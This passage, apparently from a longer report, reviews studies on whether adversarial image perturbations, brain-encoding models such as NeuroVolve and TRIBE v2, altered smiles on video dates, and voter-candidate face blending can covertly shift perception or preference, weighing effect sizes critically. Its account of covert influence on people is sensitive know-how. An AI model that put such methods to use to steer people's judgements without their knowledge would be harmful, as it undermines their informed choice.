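Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, with ε at 2, 4, 8 or 16, and let people look as long as they liked. In each of three main experiments, almost 400 people recruited online compared two versions of the same picture and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions might show an omelette, so people could not choose between them based on the picture's obvious content.

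| The two versions | How often people chose the version the networks favoured | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% | One version may simply be sharper |
| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored | 55–57% | The correctly placed perturbation may be easier to see |
| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% | The question is odd, so people may interpret it differently |

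The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, averaged over all four sizes of perturbation. Chance is 50%.

The last comparison is the best evidence that image damage does not explain people's choices. In some blocks of trials people had to choose the more cat-like omelette, and in others the more truck-like one. If they had preferred the less damaged picture, they would have chosen the same omelette for both questions. Their choices changed with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. For the mirrored perturbations, a separate control found that the correctly placed version looked more distorted, but people were not basing their choices on the distortion.

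In a further experiment, people preferred perturbations from self-attention networks to those from convolutional networks. Self-attention networks can relate distant parts of an image and rely somewhat more on shape, while convolutional networks build up an image from small neighbouring patches. The preferred perturbations contained more faint edges, often along the contours of the original object. This suggests that people were picking up weak traces of shape, though edge strength was only weakly correlated with their choices.

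*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) offers some evidence on whether people notice such changes, though it tested a different kind of perturbation, designed to mislead AI models that describe pictures. People who knew that some pictures were altered identified 42% of the altered ones when ε was 16, and 27.4% when it was 8. Viewers who are looking for alterations of this size therefore miss many of them, but the larger ones are not invisible.

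### What a bias of a few percentage points shows

With the smallest perturbations, which changed no colour value by more than 2 out of 255, people in the cat-and-truck type of comparison chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

One way to read the 52% is to suppose that people either detect the perturbation's direction or guess. If they detect it on a share *p* of trials, then

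$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.52$$

and *p* is 0.04. The perturbation would decide 4% of the choices, and half of those would have gone the same way by luck. It therefore changes the answer on about 2 trials in 100. The same figure could also come from a very slight lean on every trial, and the averages cannot distinguish the two.

The result is reliable because the experiment was large. If each person's 96 test trials were divided evenly among the four sizes, each size received about 9,300 judgements, and chance would typically move the average by only half a percentage point. But one person with 24 trials would be expected to score 12.5 instead of the 12 expected by chance. Neither that person nor an observer could tell that anything had happened, just as Carl could not tell which snacks the manipulator had induced.

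The forced choice also magnifies the influence by removing what would normally outweigh it. The two omelettes were almost identical and people had to choose one, so the perturbation could tip the choice. When participants instead saw one altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made few errors, even at the largest of the four perturbation sizes.

### The dispute over what adversarial images show

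Psychologists had already argued about the difference between a consistent effect and a large one. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported eight experiments in which most participants guessed how a machine had labelled strange pictures. Many were meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as objects with high confidence, such as a round golden blob labelled "bagel". Participants picked the network's label 74% of the time when the only alternative was a random label. When they chose among 48 labels, 88% of participants picked the network's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a fairly reliable guide to how machines misclassify pictures.

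Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the 88% was a share of participants, not of answers. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the network once on average. The original analysis counted everyone who matched it twice or more, plus half of those who matched it once. By that method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The real participants matched it on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of them matched it on half the pictures or more.

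The reply also included new experiments. In one, people saw ten pictures, each with the network's label and three others that also fit the picture. For example, a fluorescent orange curve that a network labelled "volcano" appeared with the alternatives lighter, missile and table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues generated their own pictures resembling television static. Networks classified these confidently, but people's answers were at chance.

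Zhou and Firestone explained why agreement might be shallow. People distinguish between something that looks like a dog, as a cloud can, and something that looks to be a dog. A classifier has to output a label and cannot make this distinction, and their participants had to choose a label too. This explanation fits the results of the reply fairly well, since an orange curve looks a bit like both a volcano and a lighter.

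The reply is more convincing about the size of the agreement, but it does not show that people are insensitive to everything that affects networks. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that Elsayed's team had found a real, small effect. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher minuscule perturbations spread across a whole picture, but the later forced-choice results suggest that people can, very slightly. The dispute was about whether networks are good models of human vision. To assess influence, it is useful to ask how many answers changed, as well as how many people showed some effect.

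### Stronger perturbations from robust networks

The perturbations in these experiments came mostly from ordinary networks, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks. In adversarial training, software keeps perturbing the training pictures, and the network learns to label them correctly anyway. It learns to ignore many faint patterns, so a perturbation that still changes its label has to alter something more substantial in the picture.

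The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and viewers then chose among nine kinds of animal. The limit applied to the perturbation as a whole, not to each colour value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2} \leq 30$$

Each δ is the change to one of 150,528 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. A total of 30, spread evenly, would change each value by about 20 steps out of 255. At the same resolution, Veerabadran's largest perturbations would measure at most about 24, and the main ones in the 2018 study about 49.

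With perturbations of size 30 from a robust network, about 90% of viewers' answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, viewers chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal was similarly ineffective. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with a success rate of 55%. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

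These effects are far larger than a few percentage points, but it is less clear that they involve changes people do not notice. Viewers reported a different animal, so they did notice what the change had produced. They may not have known that the picture began as a dog, because they never saw the original. If a perturbation draws recognisable features of a bird onto a dog, the altered picture partly shows a bird, and a person who says "bird" is hardly mistaken. On this reading, the robust network redrew the picture by changing very little, which is impressive but different from adding an invisible signal.

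A later experiment used changes that were closer to invisible, but measured neural activity instead of judgements. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, fitted an artificial neural network to recordings from a high-level visual area in macaques, then used it to compute nearly imperceptible changes to new pictures. In one set of tests, these changes raised activity at a chosen recording site beyond its normal range, with little effect on neighbouring sites. The researchers did not test whether the changes affected what the monkeys chose or wanted.

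### Tuning pictures to one viewer

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned pictures of ambiguous handwritten digits to individuals, which none of the human experiments so far had done. They trained networks on the answers of 246 people. Then 18 new participants each classified about 500 digits in the laboratory, and the researchers adjusted a separate network to match each person's answers. For each pair of participants, an image generator produced digits that one person's network classified as, for example, a 3 and the other's as a 5.

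When the two people gave different answers, the share of cases in which each gave the intended one was about 12 percentage points higher than with the digits from the first round. The pair split between the two answers only about 3 points more often overall. So a few hundred answers can be enough to learn something about how one person reads an unclear digit. This moves from an average customer to a particular *u* in the formula for the tuning loop, though for a judgement that nobody has much stake in.

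Robust networks are also less reliable stand-ins for people than the 2023 results might suggest. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, such as one that the first network called a lion and the second a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of other people matched a person's choice about 85 to 87% of the time, so the pictures were not simply unclear.

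The four networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because every human answer agreed with one network in the pair and disagreed with the other. Reznik and colleagues found that no network did much better than the rest. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more robust did not agree with people more often.

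These findings are compatible with the strong effects that Gaziv's team found. A robust network can identify some changes that alter what people see and still be wrong about many others, particularly when software searches for pictures that exploit its errors. A seller who uses one network to tune pictures therefore risks producing pictures that exploit the network's errors without affecting people, as with a response model that predicts clicks.

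### From a judgement to a desire

Every adversarial experiment on people described above asked what a picture showed or resembled. On the scale of effects, the results are changes in perception. Someone who finds one omelette slightly more cat-like than another has not changed what they want. Participants pressed one of two buttons to report what they perceived, not to choose between things they cared about.

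Influencing desire would require a different target, because the classifiers in these experiments have outputs for objects such as cats and trucks but not for thirst or trust. Veerabadran and colleagues ask whether a perturbation could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they did not test it. A researcher could replace the classifier with a model trained on ratings of trust, compute a perturbation within the same limits and ask people whom they would trust with their money. Even if the perturbation raised trust ratings, the experiment would not show whether people acted differently.

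The subliminal drink experiments measured wanting and choosing, but their results don't carry over to image perturbations. They used brand names and smiles, which already mean something to viewers, and the effects appeared mainly in people who were thirsty. A perturbation that makes a bottle look slightly more like ice would have to change how cold the drink seems, and that impression would then have to matter to someone deciding whether to buy it. Suppose the perturbation changes which of two bottles looks colder for 2 shoppers in 100, and one in ten of those shoppers buys a different bottle because of it. That is 2,000 changed purchases per million shoppers, which a large retailer might value even though no shopper would notice.

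Researchers keep perturbations small because they want to know whether people and networks share hidden sensitivities. A retailer has no such reason to limit changes to 2 steps out of 255 in each pixel's value, and would usually find it easier to make a visible change, such as covering a bottle in condensation.

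## Brain-recording experiments with generated images

A tuning loop can adjust images to produce a target brain response instead of clicks or ratings, using an encoding model to predict the response. Brain activity is an appealing target because it doesn't depend on what people notice about themselves or are willing to report. But a strong brain response to a picture of lemonade doesn't show that a shopper wants the lemonade or will choose or buy it.

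Researchers record brain responses to generated images in two main ways. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires a scanner and measures brain activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood flow and oxygen, according to The Decoder. It can separate places a few millimetres apart, but the signal lags several seconds behind the picture. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. It follows changes within milliseconds but is poor at locating their source.

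### How NeuroVolve builds a picture

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) present a system that designs pictures to raise or lower activity in chosen parts of the brain. It works in five steps.

1. The researchers fit an encoding model to scans of eight people, each of whom had looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The model's input is not the photograph itself but a list of 12,288 numbers, which a pretrained network computes to summarise what the photograph shows.
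2. They choose a target, such as high activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces.
3. Software starts from the list for an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the predicted activity closer to the target.
4. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture, draws a picture from the adjusted list.
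5. A second encoding model, which played no part in the search, predicts the activity from the finished picture.

To raise activity in a region *R*, the search maximises the score on the left by repeating a step much like the one on the right:

$$m_R(q) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R}\Phi(q)_v \qquad\qquad q \leftarrow q + \eta\,\nabla m_R(q)$$

Here *q* is the list of numbers, and Φ(*q*)ᵥ is the predicted activity of voxel *v*, one of the small cubes of tissue that make up the region. The score is the average predicted activity across those voxels. As with adversarial perturbations, the search follows the gradient ∇, in steps of size η. But the image doesn't have to stay close to the original pixels, so a photograph of a cat can turn into a group of human faces.

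The target can also combine regions. To activate regions *i* and *j* together, the search maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m_i + m_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}|m_i - m_j|$$

which always equals the smaller of the two predicted responses. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the search can improve it only by raising the weaker one. Starting from the cat, Chen and colleagues asked for high activity in both the face area and a region that responds to places, and got faces combined with buildings. When they asked for high activity in the face area and low activity in the place area, they got faces against a plain background.

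The second encoding model is used to screen out pictures that score well only because of the first model's errors. It can't detect errors that both models share, and they may share some because both were trained on brain recordings from the same eight people looking at the same photographs. Confirming that a picture has the predicted effect requires a new scan.

NeuroVolve can also tailor pictures to one person. The researchers made 1,000 pictures for each of the eight people and each of six visual regions, and kept the 50 with the highest predicted response. In every region, one person's top pictures resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. These responses were only predicted, but Chen and colleagues also cite their group's earlier scanner work, in which pictures tailored to an individual sometimes produced stronger responses than pictures tailored to someone else, though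 only in some of the higher visual regions.

### The amygdala test

Pictures might be expected to drive the visual parts of the brain, so Chen and colleagues ran their scanner test on the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain that is involved in emotion and is not primarily visual. They averaged the encoding models of all eight people, hoping to find pictures that would also work on other people.

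The researchers prepared five sets of 65 pictures. Three sets came from a pool of 72,000 photographs: those with the highest predicted amygdala activity, those with the lowest, and neutral ones with predictions close to zero. They made the other two sets by tuning each neutral photograph to raise its predicted activity in one version and lower it in another. The upward-tuned pictures mostly showed human faces with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. The downward-tuned ones mostly showed buildings and vehicles, with no people.

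Seven new participants lay in a scanner and saw every picture twice, for two seconds at a time. To stay alert, they pressed a button whenever a picture was immediately repeated. One participant moved too much, which left six for the analysis.

| Comparison | Higher amygdala activity | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-predicted photographs and neutral photographs | Highest-predicted photographs | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
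| Upward-tuned pictures and neutral photographs | Upward-tuned pictures | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Upward-tuned and downward-tuned pictures | Upward-tuned pictures | 4.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Lowest-predicted photographs and neutral photographs | Neutral photographs | 0.002 |
| Downward-tuned pictures and neutral photographs | No clear difference | 0.088 |
| Upward-tuned pictures and highest-predicted photographs | No clear difference | 0.870 |
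| Downward-tuned pictures and lowest-predicted photographs | No clear difference | 0.741 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets had the same effect. Tuning a neutral photograph upward clearly raised activity in these six people, but the evidence that tuning downward lowered it is weak.

For the main analysis, the researchers averaged each picture's effect over the six participants and then compared 65 pictures with 65 others. The very small *p* values therefore show that the effect would probably hold for other pictures made in the same way, but they are little evidence that it would hold for other people. In a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between participants, the advantage of the upward-tuned pictures over the neutral ones had a *p* value of 0.034. When the researchers examined the two halves of the brain separately, only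 the right amygdala showed a reliable increase. An effect on average amygdala activity is still likely, but the evidence comes from only six people.

### The best photographs as a baseline

Upward-tuned pictures did no better than the best photographs. This matters for claims that AI can make superhuman stimuli, meaning pictures that affect people more strongly than anything they could otherwise see. Doing better than a neutral photograph shows only that the tuning worked. A superhuman picture would have to do better than the strongest existing pictures, just as a supernormal egg has to do better than a real egg.

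A *p* value of 0.870 does not prove that the two sets were equally strong. The other *p* values imply that the upward-tuned pictures raised activity roughly five-sixths as much as the best photographs did, though the data are compatible with anything from about half as much to about a sixth more. A large advantage for the generated pictures is therefore unlikely, at least in these six participants.

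The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the generator. Each tuned picture had to start from a neutral photograph, and the researchers stopped the search at 95% of the largest predicted change because later pictures tended to look alike. They also tuned the pictures for an average of eight people rather than the person in the scanner. Chen and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more data from one individual might do better. The comparison photographs were the top 65 out of 72,000.

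Choosing images from a large library thus worked at least as well as generating them. A social media platform can choose from far more than 72,000 items, so it might gain little from an image generator if it wanted to raise amygdala activity. A generator would be more useful to someone who, like the lemonade seller, needs a particular object in the picture, because a library may contain no photograph of that object with a strong effect.

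Generated pictures can also look more extreme without having a stronger effect. When the researchers tuned pictures for the face area, an automatic classifier labelled 85% of the top generated pictures as faces. It labelled 60% of the photographs with the highest predicted response as faces, and only 46% of those with the highest measured response. Noise in the scans explains some of this gap, but the encoding model may also oversimplify what the region responds to.

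### Why amygdala activity is not desire

The participants looked at faces and buildings in the scanner and pressed a button when a picture repeated. Chen and colleagues did not measure liking, craving or choice, and did not claim to. On the scale of effects, their result comes before the level of feeling, because a picture of a laughing stranger could have raised brain activity in a participant who felt little about it.

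Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for reasoning from an active brain region to a state of mind. The reasoning is weak when many states activate the same region, and the amygdala responds in fear as well as in pleasure. Suppose that 20% of pictures make a viewer want something, and that amygdala activity rises for 60% of those pictures and 40% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that a picture has made the viewer want something, given that activity rose, is then

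$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.44} \approx 0.27$$

The recording has raised the probability only from 20% to 27%. To do better, a researcher would need a region, or a pattern across several regions, that responds to desire and to little else.

Activity in other parts of the brain is also hard to interpret. Upward-tuned pictures produced more activity than the best photographs in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that many neuroscientists associate with value. This could mean that people valued the pictures more. But the region also helps people recognise objects, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures took more effort to recognise because they looked slightly unnatural. The scans alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

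This search also has a practical problem. If the lemonade seller gave it a photograph of the bottle and asked for high amygdala activity, it would probably return a laughing face and no bottle. That image would meet the request but be useless for selling lemonade.

### Steering pictures by EEG

NeuroVolve does all its tuning before anyone enters the scanner. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, put a person inside the loop, so that each new set of pictures depends on the brain's response to the previous one. The goal is to find

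$$u^{*} = \arg\max_{u}\ \text{sim}\big(f(g(u)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

In this formula, *u* is a picture (not a person, as in the tuning formula), *g(u)* is the EEG it produces, and *f* extracts a list of features from that EEG. *sim* measures how closely those features match a target list. Because *g* is a brain, the software has no gradient to follow and has to learn by trial and error. It shows some pictures, raises the scores of those whose EEG came closest to the target, and raises the scores of similar pictures by a smaller amount. For example, a picture with a score of 0.20 whose EEG matches the target at 0.80 might get a new score of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26. The software then samples the next set, favouring pictures with high scores, and an image generator can blend the features of successful pictures into new ones.

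Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on simulated EEG. They trained networks to predict EEG from pictures and ran the loop on those predictions, which correlated with real EEG at between 0.28 and 0.34, not far below the estimated limit of 0.39 set by noise. Across ten simulated participants, average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 at the best step, though part of that rise comes from selecting the best step afterwards.

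Li and colleagues also ran two tasks with ten real participants, but used EEG to steer the pictures only in the matching task. In that task, participants studied a target picture for a minute and then looked at other pictures while the software recorded their EEG. The software used the EEG to choose or generate the next pictures, and participants rated how similar each one was to the target. Their ratings rose over ten steps. Similarity scores computed from the EEG also correlated with the ratings, but that analysis covers only six people because the researchers dropped the other four for poor recordings. They did not document a numerical threshold for excluding participants.

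The matching task shows that a noisy scalp recording can guide a search towards a picture the participant has in mind. This is closer to reading a response than to changing one, because the participants knew the target from the start and nothing suggests that they wanted the pictured object more at the end.

In the emotion task, participants rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant), and the software used these ratings to pick the next pictures. The average rating rose modestly, from 0.45 to 0.60, over ten steps. The software did not use EEG to choose the pictures, so this result is not evidence that anyone can improve a person's mood by reading their brain activity.

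The rise doesn't require an unusual stimulus either. The pool contained 127 pictures, mostly from collections that psychologists assembled to evoke different emotions, and anyone who learns which ones a person finds pleasant can show more like those. A fair baseline would be the pictures that other people had already rated most pleasant. Sellers may be more interested that the loop could run on ratings alone, without electrodes.

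### TRIBE v2 and the promise of viral video

An encoding model for video would let people skip the recordings. *TRIBE* (2025), by d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, introduced a model that predicts fMRI responses to video from its pictures, sound and words. The model won a 2025 competition for predicting brain activity. Its successor, TRIBE v2, came out in March 2026. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents it as a way for neuroscientists and clinical researchers to test theories without needing human subjects each time. The model's licence prohibits commercial use.

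d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, explain how it works. Three pretrained networks turn the video frames, the sound and the words into lists of numbers. A further network combines these lists over time and predicts activity across the brain. The data come from 720 people and more than 1,000 hours of scanning. Popular accounts often describe the model as trained on over 700 people, but the paper divides the data into training sets from 25 people, with about 450 hours of scans, and test sets from another 695.

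TRIBE v2 is best at predicting a group's average brain response. In the cleanest test set, its predictions correlated with that average at almost 0.4, about twice as well as the typical participant's own scan did. The model may therefore predict a group's brain response to a film clip better than a scan of one member would. It also reproduced classic findings, such as which regions respond to faces, places and written words.

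Two of the model's limits matter for influence. Its predictions were two to three times less accurate for regions beneath the cortex, where much of the brain's reward system lies, than for the cortex. D'Ascoli and colleagues also state that the model treats the brain as a passive observer, not as a producer of behaviour. It can predict the brain's response to a lemonade advertisement, but not whether the person will buy the lemonade.

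It is also uncertain whether the model is sensitive to a picture's layout. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes that the original evaluation did not check whether predictions in the early visual cortex depend on where something appears in the picture. The audit started from the hypothesis that they do not, because the model averages video features over space. If the hypothesis is right, the model would be of little help in deciding whether to put the bottle on the left or the right.

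Video makers started using the model within weeks anyway. In *Meta Built a Brain Simulator*, Ethan (2026) described running every short video through it before publishing. The creator feeds in the sound and the transcript, looks for seconds with low predicted activity, rewrites those parts and scores the video again. This is a complete tuning loop in which an encoding model provides the scores. It assumes, as the creator states outright, that "low activation = viewers scroll away". The method also leaves out the pictures, although d'Ascoli and colleagues found that video predicted brain activity better than sound or text did.

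The tool *TRIBE Virality*, by prakhar-bhartiya, converts the predictions into a "virality score" from 0 to 100 by blending five weighted scores for different brain regions. Its public page showed only 11 runs. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* discusses why such predictions appeal to marketers and advertising agencies. The Indian news outlet Aaj Tak, in *वीडियो सोशल मीडिया पर वायरल होगा या नहीं?* ("Will a video go viral on social media or not?"), cautioned readers that TRIBE v2 gives no virality score and does not predict views, which also depend on the topic, the editing and the platform's algorithm.

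### Predicted activity and YouTube replays

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested the assumption behind these tools on 48 YouTube videos of 11 kinds, including music, talks, comedy and cooking. YouTube publishes a "most replayed" curve for popular videos, which shows the moments that viewers return to. They checked whether those moments were also the ones with high predicted brain activity.

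For each second *t* of a video's first minute, Sahu and Pandey reduced the prediction to a single number:

$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}P_{t,v}^2}$$

*P* is the predicted activity at one of *V* = 20,484 points on the brain's surface. The formula squares each value, so a drop in activity counts as much as a rise, and *e* measures how far the brain as a whole departs from its resting level.

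Sahu and Pandey removed a smooth time trend from both *e* and the replay curve before correlating them. People often replay the opening of a video, and predicted activity often declines as a clip goes on, so the original curves can match even if the model has learned nothing about which moments people like. The partial correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.15, so it was indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for soundtrack loudness was similar, at 0.040.

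The test could have missed a small effect. Sahu and Pandey had decided in advance to treat correlations below 0.10 as negligible, but 48 videos were too few to establish that the true average was that small. The 90% interval ends at 0.14, which excludes larger average effects. A correlation of 0.14 would explain about 2% of the variation in replays. Noise in the replay curves does not explain the result, since the curves were reliable enough for a perfect predictor to reach a correlation of about 0.9.

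The limit applies to the average, and individual videos varied widely. The correlation was positive for 28 of the 48 videos and negative for the other 20. A creator who cut the moments of low predicted activity would therefore often have cut the moments that viewers preferred, and could not have known in advance whether a given video's correlation was positive or negative.

Sahu and Pandey also tried restricting the prediction to particular brain networks, including parts of the cortex associated with value, but this did not help. They trained another model to predict replays from all 20,484 points, and it reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did a control that ignored those points and predicted the same average curve for every video. With a stricter correction for time, the trained model matched a video's own replay curve no better than it matched the curves of unrelated videos. Without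 such checks, a company could easily publish the 0.47 in good faith as evidence that its virality score works.

Predicted activity did not identify the more popular videos either. Its correlations with views and likes were close to zero and slightly negative. This part of the test is weaker because all 48 videos were popular, with 80,000 to 9 billion views.

The model that failed seems to have been TRIBE v2. Sahu and Pandey call it TRIBE and describe it as the winner of the 2025 competition, but they name the released file as "tribev2" and cite scans of more than 700 people, whereas Meta says the competition winner was trained on only four. The result therefore appears to count directly against the newer model, which video makers are using, and to leave the original untested.

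The test leaves other possibilities open. The released version that Sahu and Pandey ran covers only the surface of the brain, so it omits the nucleus accumbens, a region beneath the cortex that responds to reward. Replaying a moment is also an unusual behaviour. People replay a moment because they missed a word or want to copy a recipe, and a video can hold someone to the end without being replayed. No one edited a video to raise its predicted activity and then checked whether more people watched it, which is what the creators are doing.

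### Forecasting behaviour and changing it

Measured brain activity has a better record of forecasting popularity than predicted brain activity. Kubota's *Want to Predict Which Videos Will Go Viral?* (2020) describes work at Stanford University in which brain activity forecast the popularity of online videos. Sahu and Pandey cite earlier studies in which the activity recorded in a small group's reward regions forecast which songs would sell or which crowdfunding projects would succeed. These studies compared whole songs or projects, which may be easier than picking out moments within one video.

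The difference may arise partly because encoding models learn the typical response. Sahu and Pandey found a weak, uncertain signal about replays in the visual features that TRIBE v2 takes in, but none in the brain activity it predicts from them. They suggest that the averaging that makes the model accurate for a typical brain also removes the variation needed to forecast behaviour.

Even if activity in a reward region reliably predicted behaviour, that would not show that raising the activity changes behaviour. For example, if an appealing picture of lemonade both raised the activity and made people buy, the activity would predict sales even if it didn't cause them. A loop that searches for images that raise the activity may then find another way to raise it, such as adding a smiling child beside the bottle, without increasing sales. To test whether tuned images change behaviour, researchers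 would have to tune pictures of the same bottle to raise activity in that region, then compare their effect on which drink thirsty people choose with that of the best ordinary photographs.

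## Behavioural experiments with altered faces and controlled rewards

A seller cares about brain activity only as a clue to what people will do. Some experiments instead measure how people judge someone they are dealing with, or what they choose. Researchers have used software to alter faces during a conversation, and to decide which of a person's choices would earn a reward.

### Smiles altered during a video date

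Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, recruited 31 single heterosexual people aged 20 to 27 for video speed dates. On each date, participants sat alone in separate cubicles and talked to a stranger for four minutes about anything they liked. The researchers planned four dates per person, and 60 took place in total.

During the call, software tracked both faces and reshaped features such as the mouth, so that a person seemed to smile slightly more or slightly less than they did. People saw their partner's altered face but never their own. Each person was meant to have four dates, one with both smiles increased, one with both reduced, and two with one person's smile increased and the other's reduced.

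Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they would want to see each partner again, first from a photograph before the date and then after the date, and the researchers analysed the change. Attraction was highest when the software had raised both smiles, by more than 0.55 standard deviations compared with mismatched dates. If the differences between dates follow a bell curve, about 7 in 10 people would feel more attracted on a date with two raised smiles than on a mismatched one, compared with 5 in 10 if the smiles made no difference. People also thought the partner liked them more, by about a third of a point, when the software had raised the partner's smile.

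Participants' answers and comments gave no sign that anyone had consciously detected the altered faces. The researchers asked first about image quality, then about whether the video link had given a fair impression of the partner. Finally, they explained that software had altered faces on some of the dates and asked participants whether theirs was one of them. Participants also did not rate partners with raised smiles as smiling significantly more, although with so few people a small difference could have gone undetected.

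A smile is normally evidence that someone is enjoying the conversation, so a smile raised by software is false evidence, and people can hardly weigh evidence they don't know they have seen. A person's attraction also depended partly on how the software had changed their own face. They never saw that change, but their partner did and presumably behaved a little differently. Men, for instance, spoke with slightly higher resonant frequencies when the software had raised the woman's smile. Some of the attraction may therefore have been a response to real warmth from a partner who was reacting to an altered smile.

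The experiment had no dates with unaltered faces, so it is hard to tell whether raised smiles increased attraction or mismatched smiles reduced it. Conversations with both smiles lowered also got better ratings than mismatched ones, which fits the second explanation. The researchers had predicted that people would simply be more attracted to a partner with a raised smile, but the evidence for that was only borderline (*p* = 0.05).

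The sample was small, and people gave their ratings minutes after meeting. Wanting to see someone again is a desire on the scale of effects, and it may not last until the next morning. Every date also involved a real partner with their own voice, jokes and opinions, so the software changed only a small part of what people responded to. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a wholly generated face could attract anyone to the same degree.

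A third party controlled how two people saw each other without either of them knowing. Arias-Sarah and colleagues call this the most dystopian way to use face filters. A dating app that wanted more second dates could try it without generating images from scratch. Arias-Sarah suggested in the University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024) that face and voice filters might need clear ethical guidelines on use and regulation, as deepfakes did.

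### Blending a voter's face into a candidate's

Software can also make a stranger look more like the viewer. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) blended photographs of more than 1,000 American voters into pictures of political candidates, so that each candidate subtly resembled the person looking. In three studies over three years, voters tended to prefer the candidate who looked more like them. The pictures were tuned to the individual, the *u* in the formula for the tuning loop, but by a fixed procedure that did not search for the best picture.

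The largest effect came from the Florida governor's race between Charlie Crist and Jim Davis. *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, Good Authority's commentary on the research, reports average ratings on a scale from about −4 (for Crist) to +4 (for Davis). Voters who saw their own face blended with Crist's averaged −0.60, and those who saw it blended with Davis's averaged 0.37. Bailenson and colleagues described this as "an extremely large effect", while the commentary called it moderate.

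A rough calculation supports the commentary. The scale is the difference between two ratings, one for each candidate, and each rating has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 if the two ratings are unrelated, and approaches 2 if everyone who likes one candidate dislikes the other. The gap of 0.97 points is therefore between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call medium.

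In better-known races the effect shrank or disappeared. Among voters choosing between George Bush and John Kerry, it appeared only in independents and people weakly attached to a party. Across the pooled experiments, resemblance made no difference to opinions of familiar politicians such as Bush, Kerry and Hillary Clinton. Party and policy had larger effects than faces did. Resemblance therefore seems to help most when voters know little else about a candidate, but the commentary points out that voters in those races often never learn what the candidates look like.

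If both campaigns used the method, a voter might get leaflets in which the Republican and the Democrat each look like them. The effects would probably cancel out, according to the commentary, but the experiments did not test this. Follow-up tests found that people reacted badly when they knew about the blending, so a campaign that used it would be taking a risk. In 2008 each picture took about 15 minutes and $20 to make. Software can now do the work automatically, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

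### Virtual characters that copy head movements

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether a computer could gain influence by imitating people. Participants in virtual reality listened to a computer-controlled character argue for a campus security policy. The character copied some participants' head movements after a four-second delay, and for the rest it replayed another participant's movements. Listeners found the copying character more persuasive and rated it more favourably. Everyone heard the same argument, so the copying must have affected how they received it.

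The British Psychological Society reported that the researchers expected such mimicry to become common in virtual reality, online chat and video games. Copying people may also make a computer seem human. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) asked participants to work out which partner was human and which was a computer. When the computer copied them, participants did worse than chance, meaning they tended to mistake the computer for the human.

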